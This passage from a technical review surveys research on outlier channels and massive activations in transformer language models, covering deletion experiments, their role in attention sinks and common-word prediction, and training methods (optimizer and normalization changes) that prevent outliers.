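They also deleted two or three outlier channels from each of five related models, using slightly looser criteria for two of the models. As a control, they deleted the same number of random channels and averaged the results of 1,000 draws. The table shows the models' cross-entropy loss when filling in missing words, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

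| Model | All channels | Without random channels | Without outlier channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

One test passage described the film *Ghostbusters* as a blend of comedy, [blank], and horror. RoBERTa filled the blank with "action". Deleting two random channels did not change its answer, but deleting its two outlier channels changed it to "dinner".

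In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on BERT-base models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks. The scores are averages over five fine-tuning runs. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are.

| Task | All channels | Without two random channels | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both |
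|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 58.4 |
| QNLI | 91.4 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| CoLA | 56.9 | 56.4 | 47.3 | 33.8 | 15.9 |
| STS-B | 89.0 | 88.9 | 56.9 | 78.1 | 35.7 |

Of the two channels, 308 matters more for sentence similarity and 381 matters more for grammar. Kovaleva and colleagues saw the same difference in their own fine-tuned models.

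Large size alone does not make a channel important. Puccetti and colleagues count a channel as an outlier only if deleting it does at least five times the usual damage on MNLI. They added this condition because some channels with equally unusual weights were harmless to delete. Deleting their outliers therefore does harm partly because of how they define outliers. They also found two channels with unusual weights in a BERT model trained from different random starting weights, but deleting one of them alone had no clear effect.

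A model can also learn tasks almost as well without these two channels, even though it comes to depend on them if they are present during fine-tuning. When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted both channels after fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 27.9 points on MNLI and 12.2 on QNLI. When they deleted them before fine-tuning, it fell by only 1.4 and 2.3 points.

The effect also occurs outside language models. Puccetti and colleagues deleted two outlier channels from a transformer image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9% when choosing among 100 kinds of object, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% when choosing among ten.

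### Deleting channels from larger models

Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outlier channels in their language models, at most seven per model. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they zeroed seven random channels. The larger rise multiplies perplexity by 7 to 11, which adds 1.9 to 2.4 to the cross-entropy loss. Deleting two channels from BERT-base does about the same damage, adding 2.2.

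The random control matches the number of deleted channels but not their size. Suppose an outlier channel has a value of 60 and ordinary channels have a root mean square of 1. Zeroing seven ordinary channels moves a token's vector by about 2.6, while zeroing the outlier moves it by 60. We would have to delete 3,600 ordinary channels to remove as much energy, which is most of the channels in a model with 4,096. The control therefore shows that an outlier channel matters far more than a typical channel, but not that it matters more than we would expect from its size.

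Raman and colleagues ran a gentler test on Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the learned normalization-layer gains furthest from the average with the average gain. This brings a channel closer to ordinary size but keeps its pattern of variation across tokens. Perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.35 when they replaced gains more than six standard deviations from the average, to 11.42 with a threshold of four, and to 61.95 with a threshold of two. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen gains never raised it above 8.04. The model evidently depends on the relative sizes of its channels, although the most extreme gains account for only a small part of the increase.

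### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed only the massive activations, at most four numbers in a text. They made the change once, at the layer where the massive activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They either set the values to zero or set each one to its mean over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

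| Massive activations | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The massive activations are therefore necessary in these two models, but how their values vary between texts hardly matters.

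There is little variation to use, at least in relative terms. For the largest activation in Llama 2 13B, with its mean of −1,277.5 and standard deviation of 14.6, the constant share of the energy is

1277.5² / (1277.5² + 14.6²) = 99.99%

The same calculation gives 99.7% for the largest activation in Llama 2 7B. It gives only 20% for an activation of median size (mean −0.3, standard deviation 0.6) in the 13B model.

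An activation with a high constant share can still carry information. A standard deviation of 14.6 is a small fraction of 1,277.5, but it is about 24 times the standard deviation of the median-sized activation, so a later layer could in principle use the variation. The mean-replacement test shows that the model does not depend on it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran a broader version of the test on image models with registers, which are extra tokens that don't represent any part of the image. In the largest of these models, massive activations occur in only one register. They fixed every channel of every register, at every layer, at its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy in the largest model stayed at 87.0%, so even the whole vector of a token with massive activations can be held constant there. In three smaller models, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points.

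The studies that deleted outlier channels from BERT and from the models of Dettmers and colleagues show that the channels are necessary. Because these studies did not hold the channels at their means, they do not show whether the models use the variation in the channels' values.

### How normalization magnifies a deletion

Zeroing a massive activation also changes all of the token's other activations, because the next layer's normalization divides the token's vector by a number that depends largely on its massive activations.

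In Llama 2 7B, the first token can have values of 2,622 and 1,547. If its other 4,094 values have a root mean square of 0.3, the root mean square of the whole vector is about 48. With all gains equal to 1, RMSNorm turns the two large values into 55 and 33, and it shrinks an ordinary value of 0.3 to 0.006. If we set the two large values to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.3, and RMSNorm turns the same ordinary value into 1. Its output for every ordinary value is then about 160 times as large as before.

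The next layer therefore receives a very different vector, with thousands of ordinary-sized entries that normalization used to shrink. Some of the damage may come from these entries rather than from the loss of the two outliers. Zeroing two median-sized activations barely changes the divisor, so that control does not test for this effect.

Replacing massive activations with their means has little effect on the normalization divisor. If the massive activations in one text are 5% above their means, the divisor changes by about 5%, and ordinary values that were close to zero stay close to zero. The two massive activations also rise and fall together, so they barely change after normalization. This explains how variation with a standard deviation of 141 in Llama 2 7B can have no effect on the output.

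A better deletion test would set the two massive activations to zero but still divide by the original 48, so that the other values aren't amplified. This would show what the two contribute directly.

Rescaling is less likely to explain the collapse of BERT, where each outlier channel holds less of the energy. Kaliaperumal's figures for layer 10 are compatible with the largest channel holding about 41% of it. Deleting that channel would make the others about 30% larger after the next normalization.

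### Models that can do without massive activations

Owen and colleagues ran the zero and mean tests on the 17 models in which they had found massive activations. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
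| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Setting the massive activations to their means was harmless in all 17 models, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. Zeroing raised perplexity by about 11% at most in eight models, multiplied it by 10 to 25 in three, and made the other six stop working. Neither size nor family predicts the result. Zeroing hardly affected the Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters, but it ruined the one with 4 billion.

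Owen and colleagues found a weak pattern but no clear explanation for why zeroing massive activations harms some models more than others. Zeroing tends to do the most harm in models where these activations appear suddenly, stay constant through the middle layers and disappear suddenly near the end. In Falcon 2 11B, where zeroing does little harm, the massive activations grow in several steps.

The test may produce this pattern. The researchers zeroed the values only at the layer where they first appeared. If one layer creates the whole value, as in Llama 2 7B, nothing replaces it, but if several layers add to it, the later ones can rebuild much of what was removed. Some of the models that seem not to need massive activations may therefore still have had them in most layers. Zeroing the values again after every layer would show whether they did. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Gemma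 7B, where zeroing is catastrophic although the largest values occur in the last layer.

Raman and colleagues got a more puzzling result when they removed massive activations at two points in the same feed-forward network. They zeroed either the huge internal units that produce these activations or the activations themselves, in the network's output. The table shows the resulting perplexity on Wikipedia text.

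| Model | Unchanged | Huge units zeroed | Massive outputs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 4.36 | 4.37 | 1.3 million |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.52 | 6.64 | 71,836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.94 | 7.15 | 21,601 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.57 | 6.24 | 1.1 million |

They conclude that removing massive activations is safe if it is done early enough. In GPT-2, which has a simpler feed-forward network, removing them at either point was nearly harmless.

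It is hard to see why the effects of the two removals differ so much, since both should leave the residual stream in a similar state. Only a matrix multiplication separates the points where they are applied, so removing the huge unit also removes the massive activations from the output. In Llama 3.2 3B, this reduced the largest output from 328 to 24.

The remaining value of 24 may explain why the removal was harmless. The ratio of the largest output to the largest unit was 0.66 before the removal and 0.65 afterwards, so the remaining value may be a smaller copy of the same pattern at another token, which could take over some of the function. This is a guess, and it does not obviously apply to Llama 2 13B, whose massive activations occur only at the first token. The paper also gives two different starting perplexities for Llama 3.2 3B on the same dataset, 5.57 and 7.83. Two other groups have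 found that zeroing massive activations in the residual stream ruins Llama models, so the harmless removal is the result that most needs replication.

Raman and colleagues also report that replacing the massive outputs with the mean of all the entries in the matrix, which is close to zero, was catastrophic. This does not contradict the other mean tests, in which Sun, Chen and colleagues used the average of the massive activation itself.

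### Controlling attention

Large values could have at least four functions: acting as a constant bias, controlling attention, making common words more likely, and holding the content that a task needs. The mean tests are strong evidence that massive activations are constants. There is also good evidence that they help control attention in many models. The evidence on common words and task content concerns outlier channels and applies to only some models.

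A constant can control attention because attention compares tokens. Each token has a key, and other tokens give it more weight if their queries match that key. A token with massive activations has nearly the same key in every text, so the model can learn queries that match it. The weight each token receives then multiplies another vector, called its value vector, and attention adds up the results. If a sink token receives weight a, the output is

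output = a × (sink's value vector) + (1 − a) × (weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors)

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that, at a given layer of Llama 2 7B, the first term was almost identical across tokens and prompts. In effect, attention uses this term to add nearly the same vector at every token, as a bias would.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, emphasize the second term more. In Llama 2 7B, the tokens with massive activations had comparatively small value vectors, so the first term adds little. But the factor (1 − a) reduces the other tokens' contribution. The tokens with massive activations received about 20% to 95% of the attention, depending on the head (one of several attention units in a layer) and the token, so attention passed on only about 80% to 5% of the update from the other tokens.

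The researchers call this a context-aware scaling factor. They also trained five versions of GPT-2, and massive activations disappeared only in the two whose attention had another way to scale its output according to the text. The sink's key stays the same, but the queries depend on the text and determine how much attention the sink receives, so a constant can help produce an effect that varies. The bias account and the scaling account are compatible, since both terms are present whenever the sink's value vector is small but not zero.

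Outlier channels also affect attention. Dettmers and colleagues zeroed them just before the attention projections and measured the largest attention weight. It fell on average from about 40% to about 20%, while zeroing random channels lowered it by at most 0.3%. Normalization cannot explain this drop, because the researchers zeroed the channels after each layer's normalization step and tested each layer separately.

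In BERT, many attention heads focus on punctuation and on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which produces vertical stripes in a plot of the attention weights. Puccetti and colleagues found that these stripes vanished from the tenth layer when they deleted the outlier channels. The plots show a single example, but the researchers also compared channel size with this kind of attention on 1,500 texts.

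Raman and colleagues studied the matrix that computes the queries. About 1% of its rows produce outlier channels in the queries that were not present in the input. Replacing these rows with their average values raised the perplexity of Llama 2 13B from 4.36 to 775, while replacing a random 1% of rows raised it only to 4.45. The key matrix behaved similarly, but the value matrix did not. We would expect this if these outliers matter for deciding where attention goes, but not for the content it collects.

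Attention sinks can also form without massive activations, as they did in a Llama-style model that Owen and colleagues trained without normalization layers.

### Favouring common words

Outlier channels could also track word frequency. A few words, such as "the" and "of", make up a large share of any text, and a model with no other information about the next word does best by predicting one of them.

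Puccetti and colleagues compared the size of BERT's outlier channels at each token with how often that token occurs in the training data. The correlation was much higher than for random channels. For channel 381, it was highest in layers 4 to 6, where deleting the channel also did the most harm. For channel 308, it was high in the early layers but weak in the later ones, where deletion did the most harm. Token frequency is therefore a plausible explanation for the importance of channel 381, but not for that of channel 308.

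They also looked for outliers in protein and speech models, which have only 30 to 40 different tokens, and found none. They suggest that the small vocabulary may be the reason. However, the image classifier has outlier channels even though it has no word frequencies.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight language models. They selected channels whose typical magnitude is among the largest 1% of all activations in that layer. These channels differ from those that hold massive activations, and most are not outliers in earlier layers. The researchers had each model predict the next token after 50,000 passages of 100 words, then repeated the test with the outlier channels set to zero. The table shows how often the models were right and how many different tokens they predicted.

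| Model | Channels zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Different tokens before | Different tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
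| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing equally many random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, zeroing the outlier channels made the predictions more varied and less accurate, because the models predicted common words less often. Consistent with this, when the researchers kept only Pythia's 36 outlier channels and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7% of the time. When they kept only 36 random channels, it was right less than 0.1% of the time.

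This experiment has an advantage over deletions deeper in a network. The model computes a score for each possible next token directly from the last layer's activations:

score of token t = Σ cᵢ uₜᵢ

Here cᵢ is the activation in channel i and uₜᵢ is a learned weight. No normalization follows, so zeroing a channel removes exactly one term from each sum. We can also split every score into a part from the outlier channels and a part from the rest.

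Macocco and colleagues used this split to test whether the outlier channels respond to the text. They measured how much these channels added to the score of "the" in passages where Pythia predicted "States", correctly or not. If the channels adapted to the text, they should have stopped favouring "the" in these passages, but they still added about 5 to its score, roughly as much as when the model predicted "the". Scores enter the probabilities as exponents, so an extra 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 148. Pythia predicted "States" only because the other channels favoured it even more strongly.

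The researchers conclude that the outlier channels act like a constant term. The channels encode which words are common in the language overall, but carry little information about the particular text. Holding them at their means would test this directly, but the paper reports only the effect of setting them to zero.

Outlier channels help many models predict common words, but not all. In OPT and Gemma, the channels' contributions to the scores of common words roughly cancel out, and zeroing the channels has little effect on accuracy. Stable LM needs its outlier channels, but it predicts fewer different tokens without them, so they must do something else. A model can also favor common words without relying on such channels. After 500 training steps, Pythia already predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often, although it had only one outlier channel in its last layer and zeroing that channel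 didn't change accuracy. The larger group of outlier channels appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000.

Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often without its outlier channels. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the different definitions of an outlier may explain the disagreement. Where the channels are deleted could also matter. Deleting channels from every layer of BERT damages the whole network, and a damaged model may predict common words more often regardless of what those channels did. Zeroing channels in the last layer leaves the earlier computation intact, so it is better evidence of what they contribute to the prediction.

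### Holding the answer to a task

The clearest evidence that outlier channels can carry information about a text comes from Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers each. They then tried to predict the answer from a single number, the activation of the channel with the highest variance, choosing one answer if it was above a threshold and the other if it wasn't. They set the threshold using 500 training sentences. The table shows accuracy on QNLI.

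| Model | Full model | One outlier channel |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-2 | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| ALBERT | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Pythia 160M | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| BERT | 90.1% | 69.7% |
| DistilBERT | 86.5% | 66.1% |
| Pythia 70M | 80.1% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa | 92.8% | 59.7% |

In four of the models, one channel is nearly enough to answer the question. The results also depend on the task. In Pythia 410M, the same method scores 47.7% on RTE, a smaller test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 71.9% for the full model. GPT-2 is the most consistent, averaging 79.7% over the five tasks with one channel and 81.9% with the full model.

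Rudman and colleagues define an outlier channel as one with at least five times the average variance, so a channel whose value is always 60 would not count. Because this definition selects channels that vary a great deal, it is less surprising that they carry information. Across all channels, predictions from those with more variance were generally more accurate. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier channel did almost as well on QNLI as the full model, although the largest one did poorly.

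Fine-tuning may also have put the answer in these channels. It trains the last layer to separate the two answers, and a channel that already varies widely is easy to use for this. The same three channels had the highest variance in GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, but their variance increased and their mean values decreased, so they became less like constants. These results therefore don't show what the channels did in the original model.

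Being able to read an answer from a channel does not prove that the model relies on that channel. Several channels often held the same answer, so the model might do just as well after losing one of them. Holding all of these channels at their means would test whether the model depends on them, because it would erase the answer they contain. A model that did depend on them would fail, whereas Llama 2 performs just as well when its massive activations are held constant.

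## Training models without large outliers

To test whether models have to develop outliers, researchers train new models with part of the design changed and compare both the outliers and the loss. Deleting a large value from a trained model shows only whether that model depends on it. Several groups have trained language models that have almost no outliers and predict text as well as ordinary ones. Outlier channels mostly disappear when nothing in training treats the channels individually. Massive activations disappear when attention has another way to ignore irrelevant text, or when no layer can add huge values to the residual stream.

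### Rotating the residual stream

In principle, a transformer works equally well in any set of axes, so its activations should have a kurtosis of about 3. Elhage and colleagues found a much higher kurtosis in a 200-million-parameter model, and they trained altered versions of it to find out what made the channels special.

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of outlier channels because it learns a separate gain for each channel. "Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" tested this by replacing LayerNorm with a version that does not subtract the mean and has a single gain for all channels. The new model reached the same loss, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. Bobby He and colleagues later removed the learned gains altogether in a 130-million-parameter model, which produced the highest kurtosis of the normalization layers they compared.

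Floating-point rounding was another possible explanation for outlier channels. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, so a model might benefit from keeping its largest features in their own channels. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating the residual stream of a trained model and adjusting the weights to match. The loss changed by far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. A trained model therefore gains nothing from its particular axes, though they could still matter during training.

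So they trained two new models with random rotations built in. In the first, every layer reads the stream through the same fixed rotation R and undoes it when writing back:

new h = h + Rᵀ f(R h)

In the second model, each read from the residual stream and each write to it has its own rotation. A learned matrix comes right before or after each rotation, so both models can compute the same functions as an ordinary transformer. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

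The first model still had outliers, though. The researchers measured R h, the vector that the feed-forward network receives, and found that its tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. The stream had a kurtosis of 3 only because its axes were different from those the layers use for their computation. Rounding R h to 8 bits would cause the same problems as in the ordinary model.

In the second model, the vectors entering the feed-forward networks had only small tails, mostly in early layers. Outliers apparently build up when all layers work in the same axes. The second model was just as good, so a transformer doesn't need special axes. These axes look like a side effect of training.

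### Why Adam can favour some channels

That left the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Most language models use Adam or a variant of it, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient:

change in weight = −η m / (√v + ε)

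Here η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v makes all weights move at similar speeds, even those with tiny gradients.

This division depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have a constant gradient of (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign, SGD moves the weights in the direction (3, 1). Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so it moves the weights in the direction (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.8, −1.4), and Adam moves by (1, −1) in the new axes. That is (1.4, 0) in the old axes, so Adam now changes only the first weight. SGD would take the same step in both cases.

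Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was the most likely remaining explanation but did not train a model with a different optimizer. A later experiment compared optimizers on a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not divide by √v. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

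Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on GPT2-style models with 130 million parameters. They trained the SGD models eight times as much as the others.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 18 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13 | 33.4 |

RMSProp divides by √v but does not average the gradients, and it still produces outliers, so the division is the more likely cause. The extra training makes the perplexities harder to compare, but the model trained with SGD and momentum has low kurtosis and still predicts well.

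He and colleagues varied the strength of the division by changing ε. Suppose one weight has a typical gradient of 10⁻³ and another has 10⁻⁶. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam moves them at nearly the same speed. With an ε of 10⁻⁵, the second moves about 11 times more slowly than the first. Increasing ε lowered kurtosis in models with 130 million parameters. It also lowered kurtosis at 7 billion parameters, but slowed learning considerably.

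Lowering the learning rate also helped in experiments by He and colleagues, where reducing the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 lowered kurtosis without slowing learning. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the rate from 0.0003 to 0.000075 reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,447 but raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. Raising the rate to 0.0012 also reduced the largest activation, to 2,723.

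The most informative optimizers are Shampoo and SOAP, which He and colleagues also tested. SOAP calculates a rotation from the gradients, applies Adam's division by √v in the rotated axes, and rotates the result back. Shampoo is closely related to doing the same with Adafactor. Models trained with SOAP had much lower kurtosis than those trained with Adam, and the same was true of Shampoo compared with Adafactor. SOAP also learned faster per step than Adam. So dividing by √v does not have to produce outlier channels, which come from doing the division in the same axes as the channels.

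### Similar tokens and large channels

The optimizer can't be the whole explanation, because kurtosis also varies greatly between models and layers trained with Adam. He et al. connect these differences to how similar different tokens' vectors are.

Take an activation matrix X with n tokens and d channels, and scale it so that the mean square of its entries is 1. We can make two tables of dot products from it. XXᵀ compares every token with every other token, and XᵀX compares every channel with every other channel. The squared entries of the two tables have the same sum. On the diagonal of the channel table are the numbers n·sⱼ², where sⱼ is the root mean square of channel j, and their squares add up to n²d times the channel-RMS kurtosis K. This gives

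n²d · K + Σ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² over i ≠ j = Σ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ² over all token pairs

If all tokens have the same energy, dividing by n²d gives a simpler form:

K + C = d × average squared cosine similarity between tokens

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average includes each token's similarity to itself. C is the rest of the second term and measures how strongly different channels rise and fall together.

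Since C cannot be negative, kurtosis can be high only if the tokens are similar. In the earlier matrix with 1,000 channels, one of them fixed at 30, two tokens have a cosine similarity of about 900/1,899, or 0.47. Squaring this and multiplying by 1,000 gives roughly 225, which is also roughly the matrix's channel-RMS kurtosis, since C is only about 1 here.

But tokens can be similar without the kurtosis being high. If we rotate the same matrix at random, the similarities between tokens stay the same, while K falls to about 1.4 and C rises to about 224. He and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their argument is not fully rigorous. They also found that the link between similarity and kurtosis depends on the optimizer. This makes sense if similarity sets an upper limit on kurtosis and Adam's bias toward the channel axes brings a model closer to that limit.

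In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in one layer. The average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8 in the same layer, and the two rose and fell together during training. We can't tell from the equation which caused the other. A channel that holds nearly the same large value at every token, as Cao and colleagues found late in training, is enough to make all the tokens similar.

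### A block without normalization layers

He and colleagues then designed a transformer layer without the usual normalization, which they call the Outlier Protected block. Normalization normally keeps the vectors at a manageable size, so removing it required other changes. The block multiplies each layer's output by a number β below 1, chosen according to the depth of the network:

new h = h + β f(h)

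It also limits the attention scores, usually by normalizing only the queries and keys. Otherwise the scores can grow until each token attends to just one other token, and training becomes unstable. An optional third change rescales the input to the feed-forward network's nonlinear function.

The new block learned as well as the standard one. After training on books, its perplexity was 18.9 at 100 million parameters, against 19.1 for the standard block. The two had equal perplexity at 320 million parameters (16.2) and 1.2 billion (13.9). With the new block, kurtosis in the 1.2-billion-parameter model never rose much above 20. When the researchers trained models of this size for longer, on about 90 billion tokens, the new block's kurtosis stayed at or below a tenth of the standard block's.

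At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis across the layers exceeded 600 with the standard block. With the new block it peaked below 10, and the loss was about the same. But these models were trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so the experiment can't show whether the losses would stay close over a full training run.

Removing normalization may not be the only reason the block works. When He and colleagues added β to a model that kept its normalization layers, the tokens became less similar and kurtosis also fell. The new block did best with SOAP. In a 125-million-parameter model, the two together gave an average kurtosis of 1.2, close to the measure's minimum of 1.

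### Separate remedies for the first token and the other tokens

Kaul and colleagues treated attention sinks and outlier channels as separate problems. Their remedy for sinks changes softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, so that the weights no longer have to add up to one. Their version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ))

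If ten tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 10%. Softmax-1 gives each about 0.6%, so attention adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

The first token is usually the sink because it is the only one that every token can see. To test this, the researchers trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all see one another. A sink still formed, but at the fifth token.

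The OrthoAdam optimizer is designed to prevent outlier channels. At the start of training, it draws a random rotation Q for each set of parameters and keeps it fixed. At each step, it rotates the gradient by Q, computes Adam's update from the rotated gradient, and rotates the update back before applying it. Unlike the rotations of Elhage and colleagues, these are used only during training and are not part of the model.

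The table compares the four combinations in a GPT2-style model with 130 million parameters. The last column shows how often the first token received more attention than any other, across all heads and tokens.

| Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 2% |
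| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 2% |

Softmax-1 removed the sink and most of the difference between the first token and the others. The first token's largest activation fell from 7,018 to 1,134, not much above the 968 at other tokens. The outlier channels remained, as the kurtosis of 144 shows. OrthoAdam removed most of the outlier channels but left the sink and the first token's high kurtosis. Massive activations and outlier channels therefore seem to have partly separate causes, at least in this model.

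The separation was less clear in a Llama-style model of the same size. OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at tokens after the first unchanged at 170, but adding softmax-1 reduced it to 7. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 elsewhere. Perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

OrthoAdam also needs a normalization layer with one gain shared by every channel, which all the models in the table have. In shorter training runs with softmax-1, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with a shared gain but 381 with a separate gain for each channel. Adam produced outliers with either kind. It seems that the optimizer and the gains can each single out particular channels, so both influences have to be removed. That would explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement when they changed only the normalization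 layer. SOAP may be an exception, because He and colleagues used it with ordinary LayerNorm and got a kurtosis of 5.1.

### Training on a trillion tokens

The largest test of this idea by amount of training data comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters using an optimizer called Muon. For each weight matrix, Muon takes the averaged gradient G, factors it, and drops the middle factor:

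G = U Σ Vᵀ becomes U Vᵀ

The middle factor Σ contains the gradient's strength in each direction. Without it, the update is equally strong in every direction. If we rotate the axes, Muon's update rotates with them, so the channels have no special role.

The normalization gains could still favour particular channels, so Park and colleagues replaced them with a single gain. The embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, could also do so because they were still trained with Adam to save compute. To spread any outliers over many channels, they added a learned matrix after the embeddings, and a second one before the output. Engineers can merge both matrices into the neighbouring weights after training, so the finished model has a standard design.

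They first trained six versions on 100 billion tokens each. The last column is the average score on ten benchmarks.

| Version | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon for everything | 361 | 11.7 | 41.0 |
| Muon and a single gain | 67 | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| Muon and embedding matrices | 703 | 12.3 | 40.0 |
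| Muon, single gain and embedding matrices | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 |

Changing the optimizer alone made little difference. Only the version with all three changes kept its kurtosis near zero throughout training, and before quantization it performed about as well as the Adam model. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues' finding that a better optimizer is not enough if each channel still has its own gain.

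Park and colleagues then trained the full version and an Adam model on one trillion tokens each. The full version took only about 2% longer to train. With weights and activations in 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on the benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for the Adam model and between 26.2 and 29.3 for twelve published models of similar size. Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing gives about 25%, so the other models had lost most of their ability.

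The advantage is much smaller if engineers rotate the activations after training. With simple 4-bit rounding, perplexity was 46 for the new model and 14,476 for the Adam model. With SpinQuant, which uses learned rotations, it was 13.7 for the new model and 14.9 for the Adam model. A model that already has outliers can therefore get most of the benefit without being retrained.

The model without outliers still had attention sinks. In the Adam model, queries and keys had their largest values in a few channels, and most tokens other than the sink received negative attention scores. In the model without outliers, the large values were spread over many channels and the scores were more balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the same attention behaviour can arise from quite different activations. For example, a sink with a score of 0 among tokens at −10 gets the same weight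 as a sink with a score of 10 among tokens at 0.

### Giving attention another way to do nothing

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model would still develop massive activations if it had another source of constants for attention. They gave each attention head a learned key k′ and value vector v′ that do not belong to any token. A query q then distributes its attention over one more item:

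weights = softmax(q·k₁, …, q·k_T, q·k′)

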